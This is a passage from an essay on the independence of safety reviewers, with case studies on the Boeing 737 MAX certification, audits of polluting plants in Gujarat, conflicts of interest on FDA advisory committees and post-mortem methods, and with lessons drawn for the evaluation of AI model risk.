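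On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a MAX belonging to Lion Air. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention cutting the power, which had saved the plane. The next morning a different crew took off in the same plane, countered MCAS more than twenty times and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

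After another false reading, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 more people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

Reviewers on the FAA's own payroll might not have stopped MCAS. They would have had less to fear from Boeing's managers, but they might never have learned enough to object. Boeing also had influence within the FAA. The House committee documented cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing and overruled their own technical experts. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much certification work, and 49% believed safety concerns would not be addressed.

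### Pressure on Boeing's reviewers

In November 2016, while the MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives. About a third of respondents felt "potential undue pressure" from managers over safety-related approvals, according to Bloomberg. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the survey, wrote that more than 500 people responded and 29% of them worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

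The survey covered staff from several airliner programs, so it can't show how much pressure the MAX's reviewers felt. People who feel pressure may also resist it, and more than 80% of respondents were confident that procedures existed to deal with it. In its presentation of the results, Boeing did identify the underlying problem, which is that "conflict can occur" when employees have to approve technical proposals they developed. The House investigators received the survey from a whistleblower, not through Boeing's formal document production.

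Boeing asked its representatives similar questions after the crashes. The Spokesman-Review reported that in 2019, 44% had felt undue pressure from management and 37% were concerned about retaliation. Boeing hired a consultancy to repeat the survey in 2022, and 24.1% had some concern about retaliation for reporting interference, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*. In the same survey, 49% said interference had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it had got worse.

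These figures suggest an improvement after 2019, though the questions may have differed between surveys. Boeing also had an interest in good results from a survey it had paid for. The FAA separately interviewed Boeing employees between May and July 2021, and 35% of them raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to Aviacionaldia (2021). HeraldNet's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* reported that it was unclear how many people the agency had interviewed or how representative they were. One interviewee said that pressure from design engineers "happens all the time".

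In a letter to Boeing quoted by Stars and Stripes (2021), the FAA traced the problem to the company's structure. Boeing had a strong influence on how the representatives "are appointed, managed, and allowed to perform authorized functions". A manager with that much influence doesn't need to threaten anyone, because an engineer who wants a better assignment next year can work out which objections will be unwelcome.

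The FAA has sometimes tried to punish interference. In August 2020 it proposed $1.25 million in civil penalties over alleged pressure on its representatives at Boeing's 787 plant in South Carolina (Werfelman, 2020, *FAA Says Boeing Pressured Agency Designees*). Complaints continued after the reforms that followed the crashes. In April 2024 the engineers' union SPEEA (2024) alleged that managers had retaliated against two representatives who insisted that Boeing re-evaluate earlier engineering work on the 777 and 787. One of them had already left the company. This is only the union's side, presented during a dispute over access to Boeing's own report on the incident.

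### What changed after the crashes

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve the people who serve as its representatives, and supervisors at the manufacturer may not interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, which should cover a discovery like the ten-second simulator test. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates work on critical new design features.

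These changes address the failures in the MCAS review fairly directly, but the representatives still work for Boeing. Two months after the act, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General published *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. The report made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted, but said it was not clear whether the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk safety concerns at Boeing's unit.

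The act created an expert panel to examine the safety culture of companies with delegated authority. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit and given it a more independent reporting line, which reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But it found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough.

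A month before the panel reported, a plug filling an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in mid-air. The FAA had issued that plane's airworthiness certificate itself, as it had for every new MAX since taking the job away from Boeing's representatives in 2019. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold the plug were missing. The cabin's interior wall would have hidden this from anyone inspecting the finished plane, so even an inspector with no stake in Boeing could miss a mistake made weeks earlier on the assembly line.

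The FAA has since returned this task to Boeing. It renewed the company's delegated authority for three years from June 2025. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 planes, in alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. After eight months, according to the FAA (2026), the findings about production quality were comparable whether Boeing or the FAA had issued the certificates. Boeing resumed issuing certificates for all planes of both types on 20 July 2026.

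Alternating by week was a sensible way to run the test, because the same factories built the planes in both sets of weeks. But the FAA's announcement included no figures, and Boeing's representatives knew during the trial that the agency was comparing their work with its own. They have less reason to be careful now that the trial is over, although the FAA says it will continue its audits and inspections. The test also covered only production, and the MCAS flaw was in the approved design, so even a perfectly built MAX would have had it.

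The FAA has kept closer control of design. Before it approved the MAX 7, a shorter version of the plane, in August 2026, it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, system safety assessment and human factors (FAA, 2026). This division of work is sensible. Boeing and the FAA can both inspect a finished plane and compare findings, but a judgement about how pilots will react to an unfamiliar failure is much harder to check.

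The FAA's relationship with Boeing has also become friendlier. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) quotes the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, as saying that the aim was not to soften the requirements but "to be more collaborative in the decision-making process". After the panel blew out, the agency limited Boeing to 38 MAX planes a month. It raised the limit to 42 in 2025, and in May 2026 Bedford said it backed an increase to 47. The performance of Boeing's factories may well justify these increases, but the pressure to deliver more planes will fall partly on employees who now sign the certificates again.

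### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The history of the MAX can't show how much it matters who pays the reviewer, because nobody knows what reviewers paid by someone else would have done with the same aircraft. An experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat compared auditors who were paid in different ways.

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules were otherwise strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

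*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

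The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, to new rules for two years. The other 240 kept choosing and paying their auditors as before.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy while keeping the average at 45,000 rupees. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

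### False readings just under the limit

Late in the second year the researchers also sent teams to re-check a sample of plants under the old rules. The clearest evidence of cheating was in the readings for particulate matter, the fine solids in chimney smoke. At plants under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of readings were within the legal limit, but 59% of the re-checks were above it.

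The auditors' false readings clustered just below the limit:

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the re-checks did not. Clustering alone would not prove fraud, because plants might clean up just enough to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit where most of them already were. In either case, though, the re-checks would have clustered there too. A reading slightly under the limit was probably convenient to invent because it passed without looking suspiciously good. Some of the plants were in fact much cleaner than their auditors reported, perhaps because making up a number was cheaper than measuring a low one.

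Under the old rules, re-checks found that 56% of readings across all pollutants were within the limit, but auditors falsely reported another 29% as compliant. The new rules cut this false reporting by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the plants under the new rules. Because the same firms told the truth more often when their client could not choose, pay or drop them, the new system attracting more honest auditors does not explain this difference.

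Plants also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, or about a fifth of the typical variation in readings. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41, and it falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. Most of the reduction came from water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution.

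The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used its powers. It took its most severe measures, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, in under 10% of cases where readings were less than one and a half times the limit, and in more than 70% where they were above ten times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit, and more accurate audits changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them.

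### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers applied the new rules as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment, re-checks or accuracy bonuses each contributed. They judged the sample too small to test each rule separately, and they had good reasons to think some would fail on their own.

Even if a central fund paid the auditors, plants that chose their own auditor could still pick a lenient one. Re-checks would make cheating riskier, but a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Random assignment makes that reputation worthless. But a randomly assigned auditor still has a reason to invent the numbers if the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling. Without re-checks, a generous fee might just increase the auditor's profit or provide money to share with the plant.

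Auditors under the new rules reported more pollution in the first year, before the bonuses began, so the other parts of the package seem to have had an effect on their own. When the bonuses started, the pollution these auditors reported rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. This is some evidence that the bonuses also had an effect, but because every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, another change at the start of that year could in principle explain the rise.

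Tentative evidence also suggests that the re-checks helped. Auditors who had recently had a client's readings re-checked became more accurate at plants under the old rules, where they had not previously expected checks. Central payment and random assignment did not apply at those plants, so those two changes were probably not the only reason audits became more accurate.

Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300, though they call these numbers "far from definitive". The experiment lasted only two years, and with more time plants and auditors might have found ways around the rules, such as bribing the people who did the re-checks.

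### Auditors who believe their own bias

The auditors in Gujarat were often lying. Auditors who write down a reading without taking a sample know that it is false, and the risk of being caught gives them a good reason to stop. That risk does much less to prevent motivated reasoning, because people who engage in it usually believe their own conclusions.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested this second kind of bias in experiments published in 2010. Participants acted as auditors associated with either the buyer or the seller of a company, and estimated what the company was worth. Both groups had the same information, and the experimenters offered to pay them for private estimates close to an impartial one. Those on the seller's side still gave higher values than those on the buyer's.

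This seems to contradict the result from Gujarat, where auditors improved sharply once their incentives changed. Duflo and colleagues knew of earlier work by Bazerman and others arguing that auditors are psychologically unable to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. They treated their experiment partly as a test of whether such ties could persist after incentives changed.

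The two results are compatible if the kind of judgement matters. An auditor who has measured a concentration of particulates has little room for interpretation, whereas two people can honestly disagree about the value of a company. Accuracy bonuses should therefore work best against fabrication. For ambiguous judgements, preventing the affiliation should help more, and random assignment does this at least partly. The laboratory evidence comes from brief role-play with small payments, which lacks the professional standards that might restrain a real auditor. It also lacks years of friendship with a client and the hope of another contract, so real bias could just as easily be larger as smaller.

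Credit ratings are closer to risk forecasts than pollution readings are, because they estimate the chance that a borrower will default. A 2011 study by Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that one rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side. Disagreements between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Distance from the client seems to have improved judgement there too, although the teams may have differed in other ways.

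### Checking a forecast of AI risk

The re-checks in Gujarat were possible because a second team could return to the same chimney, typically within ten days, measure it with the same method and compare its reading with the auditor's. Each auditor submitted many readings, so the researchers could distinguish consistent bias from occasional errors.

A forecast of an AI model's risk can't be checked against such a reading. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of a serious accident at 1% per launch when it is really 5%. It would take 59 launches to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one accident. Even then, one accident would not prove the evaluator wrong, because a 1% risk would also produce at least one in 59 launches about 45% of the time. After that many launches, the company would have replaced the model many times, and an evaluator whose pay depended on accuracy would have waited years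 for the first bonus.

Some of the work behind such a forecast can be re-checked. A second team with the same access to a model can rerun a test of whether the model helps with a dangerous task and compare its score with the first team's. That would catch invented or careless results, much as the return visits did in Gujarat. It would not settle whether a given score means that the model is safe to launch, and sincere bias can affect that judgment the most.

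Random assignment and pooled payment should be easier to transfer to AI than accuracy bonuses because they do not require anyone to know the true risk, but they do require enough qualified evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers could use. Frontier AI has far fewer evaluators, and each would need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial auditing, where getting to know a client is expensive, though this would also give social ties more time to form.

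Someone also has to make companies accept the reviewers assigned to them. In Gujarat, the regulator told the plants in writing that new rules applied, and a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure. Without such a regulator, an AI company can keep choosing its evaluators even if someone else pays them.

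## Drug approval in the United States: excluding advisers with financial ties

The pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly once plants could no longer choose or pay them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already picks its own outside advisers on new drugs, but many of the specialists it wants have consulted for drug companies, given paid talks for them or bought their shares. Its main safeguard against these conflicts of interest is recusal. Researchers have compared thousands of the advisers' votes with their financial ties.

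### How the advisory committees work

The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees, each covering a field such as cancer drugs or vaccines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how they work in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). The two committees that review opioids, for example, each have 11 core voting seats, including one for a consumer representative. The FDA can add temporary members who know the subject of a particular meeting. A committee may also include one industry representative, who doesn't vote and is exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules.

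Meetings are public. The company usually presents its case, members of the public can speak, and the committee often votes on a question such as whether the FDA should approve the drug. The vote doesn't bind the FDA, although BioPharma Dive reports that the agency and its committees often agree.

Before a meeting, each member fills in a confidential form listing any investments, contracts, grants and other interests related to the topic, including those of a spouse or dependent child. If the meeting could affect those interests, federal law generally bars the member from taking part unless the FDA grants a waiver. It can do so if its need for the member's expertise outweighs the potential conflict, or if the interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect their work. The FDA can also authorise someone to take part despite an "appearance issue", such as a close relationship with a person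 who has a stake in the result.

In January 2025, the FDA gave a waiver to an adviser who was reviewing an injection for leg pain and owned shares worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in two competing companies. The agency considered the adviser's expertise necessary and noted that the shares made up less than 5% of their investments outside real estate. This was the only waiver the Government Accountability Office found for 17 meetings about opioids and other painkillers between June 2018 and May 2025. Of 496 invitations to those meetings, 15 ended in recusal.

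Outsiders can't easily tell whether a recusal rate of 3% means that the FDA mostly invites people without conflicts or that it applies a lenient test. The agency used to publish a ten-step procedure for recusal decisions, but withdrew it in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026.

### Limits on waivers and changes since 2025

In the early 2000s, the FDA automatically excluded advisers only if they had more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, invested in an affected company. In 2007, Congress tightened the rules by barring advisers from taking part in a matter if their advice could affect their own or their immediate family's finances, unless the FDA needed their "essential expertise".

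The law also capped the share of meeting places that could go to people with waivers or similar exceptions. The FDA had to calculate this share for 2007. The cap was 95% of that figure in 2008 and fell each year to 75% in 2012. If the 2007 share had been 20%, for example, the 2012 cap would have been 15%. The FDA's draft guidance at the time also set a $50,000 limit on allowable financial conflicts, which Pink Sheet (2007), a trade publication, expected to rule out many serving members.

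Congress abolished the cap in 2012, but waivers stayed uncommon. From 2015 to 2024, the number granted each year never exceeded 4% of meeting participants.

In April 2025, then FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced that employees of drug companies and other regulated firms would no longer serve on the agency's advisory committees where the law allowed their removal, with rare exceptions. In BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'*, health policy researcher Genevieve Kanter doubted that this would "move the needle much". The industry representatives had never had a vote, and the directive did not address the scientific members' ties to companies.

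The committees have also met less often. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter from the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 38 meetings in 2024 but only 11 between January and 6 November 2025. Excluding advisers with conflicts does little good if the agency doesn't ask the committees for advice. In September 2026 the FDA began a national campaign to recruit new members (FDA, 2026).

A dispute in 2026 showed that the choice of advisers also matters. In July, an FDA committee considered easing restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Perrone (2026) had reported in June that the panel would include people who promoted these drugs, in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of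 interest. The committee narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or beneficial, according to Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*. Someone who has publicly promoted a treatment may find it as hard to vote against as someone who owns shares in the company that makes it, but a financial disclosure form won't necessarily reveal that promotion.

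### Removing the conflicted votes

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined the public records of 221 meetings that 16 drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting adviser declared a conflict. Advisers declared conflicts in 28% of their appearances, but only about 1% of committee members' appearances led to recusal.

The researchers found 76 meetings with a usable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. Where any voters had a conflict of interest, the researchers recounted without those people's votes. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, and stayed the same at 4. The majority's decision did not change at any meeting.

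The smaller margins are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. Many of these votes were unanimous in favour of the drug, and removing anyone from a unanimous committee makes the margin smaller. A 12–0 vote becomes 9–0 without three conflicted members, even though those three agreed with everyone else.

Comparing advisers at the same meeting is more informative. Those with a tie to any affected company were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues without one (95% confidence interval 3% to 17%). That would mean a 66% chance of a yes vote instead of 60%. For advisers with ties to the drug's own maker, only 11 meetings were usable, which is too few to rule out a large bias in either direction.

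The FDA's supporters praised the unchanged results as proof that its conflict rules worked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*. The finding is more credible because leading critics of the agency produced it. However, it covers only four years, and excluding advisers with conflicts would have changed the result of a vote the following year. In 2005, a committee considered the risks of three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Advisers who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for advisers without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

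Bias can do harm in close votes, but its effect can't be seen in unanimous ones, where removing a few votes would not change the outcome. Close votes are also likely to involve ambiguous evidence, which leaves more room for motivated reasoning.

### Ties to one company or several

Pham-Kanter, who later commented on Makary's directive, assembled a much larger set of votes in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), covering 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) reports that two earlier studies, one commissioned by the FDA, had found no statistically significant link between financial ties and votes.

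She measured the effect as an odds ratio. The odds of a yes vote are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. The last column below converts her results into probabilities for a drug that an adviser with no ties has a 50% chance of voting for.

| Adviser's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
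| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Sponsor's advisory board, with no such role at a competitor | 4.97 | 83% |

Advisers who depend only on the sponsor, the company seeking approval, may have more to lose by voting against it than advisers who also work for its rivals and so have interests on both sides. Similar reasoning supports limiting the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client.

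Advisers with ties to several companies showed no statistically significant bias, but the p-value of 0.48 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.75 for their odds ratio. That range includes the 1.49 found for advisers with ties only to the sponsor. The study therefore gives good evidence that sponsor-only ties go with favourable votes, but much weaker evidence that ties to several companies are harmless. The estimate for advisory boards is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 15 by the same calculation.

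### Why a correlation does not prove bias

A company is likely to invite people who already think well of its drug onto its advisory board. If it chose only such people, they would vote for the drug more often than other advisers even if the company's money never changed anyone's mind, and the data could look just like Pham-Kanter's.

Lurie and colleagues also found that advisers with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely than colleagues without ties to vote for the drug, even though a rival's success would usually be bad for the competitor. Financial interest alone does not easily explain this result. The researchers suggest that working with any drug company may reflect a generally favourable attitude to the industry.

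The link between conflicts and votes also depends on how a conflict is defined. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found that advisers with conflicts voted for approval slightly more often under the FDA's narrow definition, but less often under a broader one. Advisers' expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better than financial conflicts did.

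The correlation could also understate the bias. The FDA had already recused some people with serious conflicts, so their votes are missing from the data. And if members with financial ties persuade colleagues without them, the two groups will vote alike even though the ties have changed the result.

Recusal can help even when it is unclear which explanation is right. If a company hires only its supporters, recusing them still stops the company from influencing who sits on the committee. But recusal would then remove known supporters while leaving known critics in place, so the remaining committee could be biased against the drug.

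### What strict exclusion costs

The main argument against strict exclusion is that the people who know most about a drug often have ties to its makers. In 2005, a committee considered whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart. No cardiologist took part, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict of interest.

An earlier version of Cooper and Golec's paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, reported that after the 2007 law in effect excluded people with conflicts, the average expertise of committee members dropped sharply and votes for approval became more common. If financial ties had been the main reason for approval votes, excluding those advisers should have made such votes less common. Perhaps less specialised members were easier for companies to persuade. But other things may have changed at the same time, including which drugs the FDA brought to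 its committees, and it is hard to separate these causes by comparing votes before and after the law.

Excluding people can also leave seats empty. In 2012, the last year of the cap on waivers, vacancy rates reached 24%, according to Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform*. The rate was higher in 2024, at 28%, long after Congress had removed the cap. According to the FDA's *Fiscal Year 2024's Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures*, the agency contacted 762 people about meetings that year, of whom 49 did not serve because of potential conflicts and 264 for other reasons. Conflicts accounted for about one in six of those who did not serve. That share may understate the effect of the rules, since experts who expect the FDA to exclude them may never apply.

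Lurie and colleagues argued that the FDA could find enough independent experts if it tried harder. Seven of the 16 committees in their study had conflicts in at most 20% of appearances. But the anaesthetics committee had a rate of 51%, and some fields may simply have fewer independent specialists. Cancer seems to be one such field. The cancer drugs committee received 24 waivers between June 2018 and September 2024, more than any other drug committee.

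Committees lose less expertise if they let conflicted experts speak but not vote, rather than excluding them. The 2007 law explicitly allowed waivers on those terms. In the muraglitazar case, the cardiologist could have explained the heart data and left the judgement to others. However, an expert who speaks could still sway the people who vote. At AI companies, letting shareholders advise but not vote would likewise be more practical than excluding them all from the room.

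Very broad rules can also defeat their own purpose. According to an older National Academies report, the definition of a disqualifying interest had grown to cover almost every adviser. The FDA had to consider waivers for nearly every meeting, which made the system look compromised.

### Ties that recusal misses

Patient and consumer representatives rarely take money directly from drug companies, but they often help run charities that do. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, checked the representatives at 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11%, the sponsor of the drug under review was one of the donors.

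These figures probably understate the problem, because the researchers assumed that a group had no drug-company donors if they couldn't identify any. The figures do not show that the money changed any votes. Some patients may want a new drug approved simply because they are ill and have few other options.

The FDA treats this kind of tie as an appearance issue, not as a conflict that requires recusal. It publishes its waivers for financial conflicts but not its authorisations for appearance issues, which it grants at 27% of meetings. Some representatives may not report the tie. The relevant part of the disclosure form, "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form and doesn't explicitly mention advocacy groups.

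Payments made after the vote are even harder to catch. The form asks about past and current interests and deals under negotiation, but a company can hire an adviser a year later without having promised anything beforehand. Advisers who know that companies tend to hire friendly experts can infer which vote is better for their careers. In 2018 the journalist Charles Piller reported in the magazine Science that many physicians who had served on FDA committees later received substantial payments from the makers of drugs they had reviewed, or from competitors.

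Such payments aren't necessarily rewards, since companies want to work with leading specialists regardless of how they voted. A cooling-off period, which bars advisers from taking a company's money for some time after they have judged its product, would reduce the temptation without requiring anyone to prove a motive. Some outside assessors of AI models already work under such rules. But some experts would refuse to serve if they had to give up future work.

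### Disclosure as a substitute

Disclosing financial ties seems to offer a way to keep expert advisers while letting their audience allow for any bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this idea with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Some participants estimated how much money was in a jar and earned more for closer estimates. They saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, so each also received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely.

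The experimenters paid some advisers according to the accuracy of an estimate made by the person they advised. They paid the rest more if the estimate was too high, which gave those advisers a conflict of interest. Only some of the people who received conflicted advice learned how their adviser was paid.

Advisers without a conflict suggested an average of about $16, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. People who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were higher than those of people who didn't know.

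Cain and colleagues give two reasons why disclosure can make advice worse. Advisers may feel morally free to exaggerate once they have given fair warning, and they may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say. Listeners, meanwhile, know the advice is biased but not by how much.

The effect may well be weaker among FDA advisers than among strangers guessing the value of a jar of coins, because advisers speak in public, in front of other specialists who can challenge a bad argument. Later experiments point to a partial remedy. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), people corrected for biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. Disclosure should therefore work better alongside an independent evaluation than as a replacement for one.

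The FDA's experience suggests that disclosure alone doesn't remove conflicts of interest. Before 2002, officials typically announced that an adviser had a waiver and gave no details. New guidance that year required them to disclose the type of conflict and its approximate value at meetings about specific products, and they almost always did. But Lurie and colleagues found little change in how often advisers had conflicts or missed meetings because of recusal.

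### Aducanumab

In November 2020, an FDA committee considered Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Its later analysis of a larger set of data showed a small benefit at the highest dose in one trial and no benefit in the other. The FDA asked whether the favourable trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

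The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market based on an indirect sign that it is reasonably likely to help patients. The sign was that aducanumab removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The agency had not asked the committee to vote on whether removing amyloid was a good enough reason to approve the drug.

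Three committee members resigned in protest. One of them, the neurologist David Knopman, had been recused from the vote because he had worked on one of the trials. He had publicly criticised the evidence for the drug, so the rule excluded a well-informed sceptic.

An agency can have good reasons to overrule its advisers, and the decision was the FDA's responsibility, not the committee's. But the FDA approved the drug on grounds that the committee had not voted on, and so avoided a direct test of its reasoning. Stricter recusal would not have prevented the approval, because no voting member had accepted the trial as primary evidence.

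## Whether post-mortems improve later decisions

Unlike recusal, a post-mortem usually leaves the same people in charge and tries to improve their next decision. Holding a review is not enough to ensure that improvement. NASA investigated Starliner's early flights and still launched a crew without resolving the thruster problem.

### How to run a post-mortem

The after-action review, which the military devised, is a widely used form of post-mortem. *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations*, a systematic review of methods from fields such as aviation and firefighting, lists the after-action review's four main questions: what was supposed to happen, what actually happened, why the two differed, and what people can learn.

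A launch needs a more detailed review because it follows many decisions by different people. Suppose an AI company releases a model and discovers three weeks later that the model gives dangerous instructions to anyone who asks in Welsh.

The reviewers first build a timeline from test logs, messages and meeting notes. They do this before they interview anyone, because people's memories shift once they know the result. The timeline shows that the safety team tested the model in English in May, that a contractor reported a worrying answer in Welsh on 2 June, and that the people at the launch meeting approved the release on 5 June.

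They then establish what the people involved in each decision knew at the time and could easily have found out. The contractor's report had reached a shared inbox, but nobody at the launch meeting had seen it.

Reviewers next look for contributing causes, and they usually find several. If a safety filter failed in Welsh, for example, they might find that the test plan covered only English, that nobody was responsible for reading the inbox, and that a date promised to customers left no time for more tests. A review that stopped at the filter's failure would fix the filter and leave the other causes in place. NASA's early Starliner investigations often stopped short in this way.

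Each action that follows from a post-mortem needs one owner and a date. For example, "Improve multilingual testing" could become "The head of testing adds twenty languages to the standard tests by 15 August", so that one person is responsible for the work and someone can check whether it was done.

The last step is a follow-up check, which The Cove's *Optimising Feedback*, advice for Australian soldiers, recommends scheduling four to six weeks after the last review of a big exercise. The check should cover whether the action worked as well as whether the owner completed it. In this case, that means trying the Welsh requests again, and then some in a language that nobody has tested.

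### Blameless reviews

Engineers who keep online services running often hold "blameless" post-mortems. They assume that everyone involved acted reasonably given what they knew, and ask why the mistake was easy to make. If an engineer deletes a customer database with a mistyped command, the reviewers ask why one command could do so much damage. The engineer can describe exactly what happened without fear of punishment. *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, similarly tells hospital leaders to avoid blaming any individual for what went wrong.

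Fear of blame seems to suppress information. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), cite research on staff appraisals. Raters are typically less accurate when they know that administrative decisions depend on their ratings, and people who expect punishment share less. The management scholar Amy Edmondson asked executives how many failures in their organisations were truly blameworthy, and they usually guessed 2% to 5%. When she asked how many were treated that way, they said 70% to 90%.

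The main objection to blameless reviews is that they can attribute every failure to "the process", so that nobody in particular has to change. People already tend to credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on circumstances, and a blameless review gives them a respectable way to do so. Myers, Staats and Gino (2014), in *'My Bad!'*, argue that people learn more from a failure when it is clear that they were responsible for it.

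This objection is weak in the case of the engineer who mistyped a command, because the engineer gained nothing from the error. It is much stronger for a launch, because an executive who set aside a warning may have earned a bonus by doing so, and a review that assumes good judgement would miss the effect of that incentive. A company could promise not to punish people for what they tell the reviewers, though the promise should not cover anyone who hid evidence. Its board could separately hold the person who approved the launch to account.

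### What studies of debriefs measured

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined the results of 46 samples, with a total of 2,136 individuals or teams. Those who held debriefs (short, non-punitive reviews of a specific event) performed 0.67 standard deviations better than those who did not. Without three unusually large results, the difference was 0.54.

The paper describes the main result as an improvement of about 25%. The percentages in the paper match a shift in rank rather than a 25% drop in mistakes, so debriefs would move a team in the middle of the group without them from the 50th percentile to about the 75th.

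Many of the studies did not assign people to debriefs at random, so the teams that held them may have been better to begin with. But studies that compared the same people before and after a debrief found about the same effect as those that compared separate groups. The effect varied more with how researchers measured performance, from 1.07 standard deviations for subjective ratings to 0.58 for objective measures. Some raters may have seen the improvement they expected.

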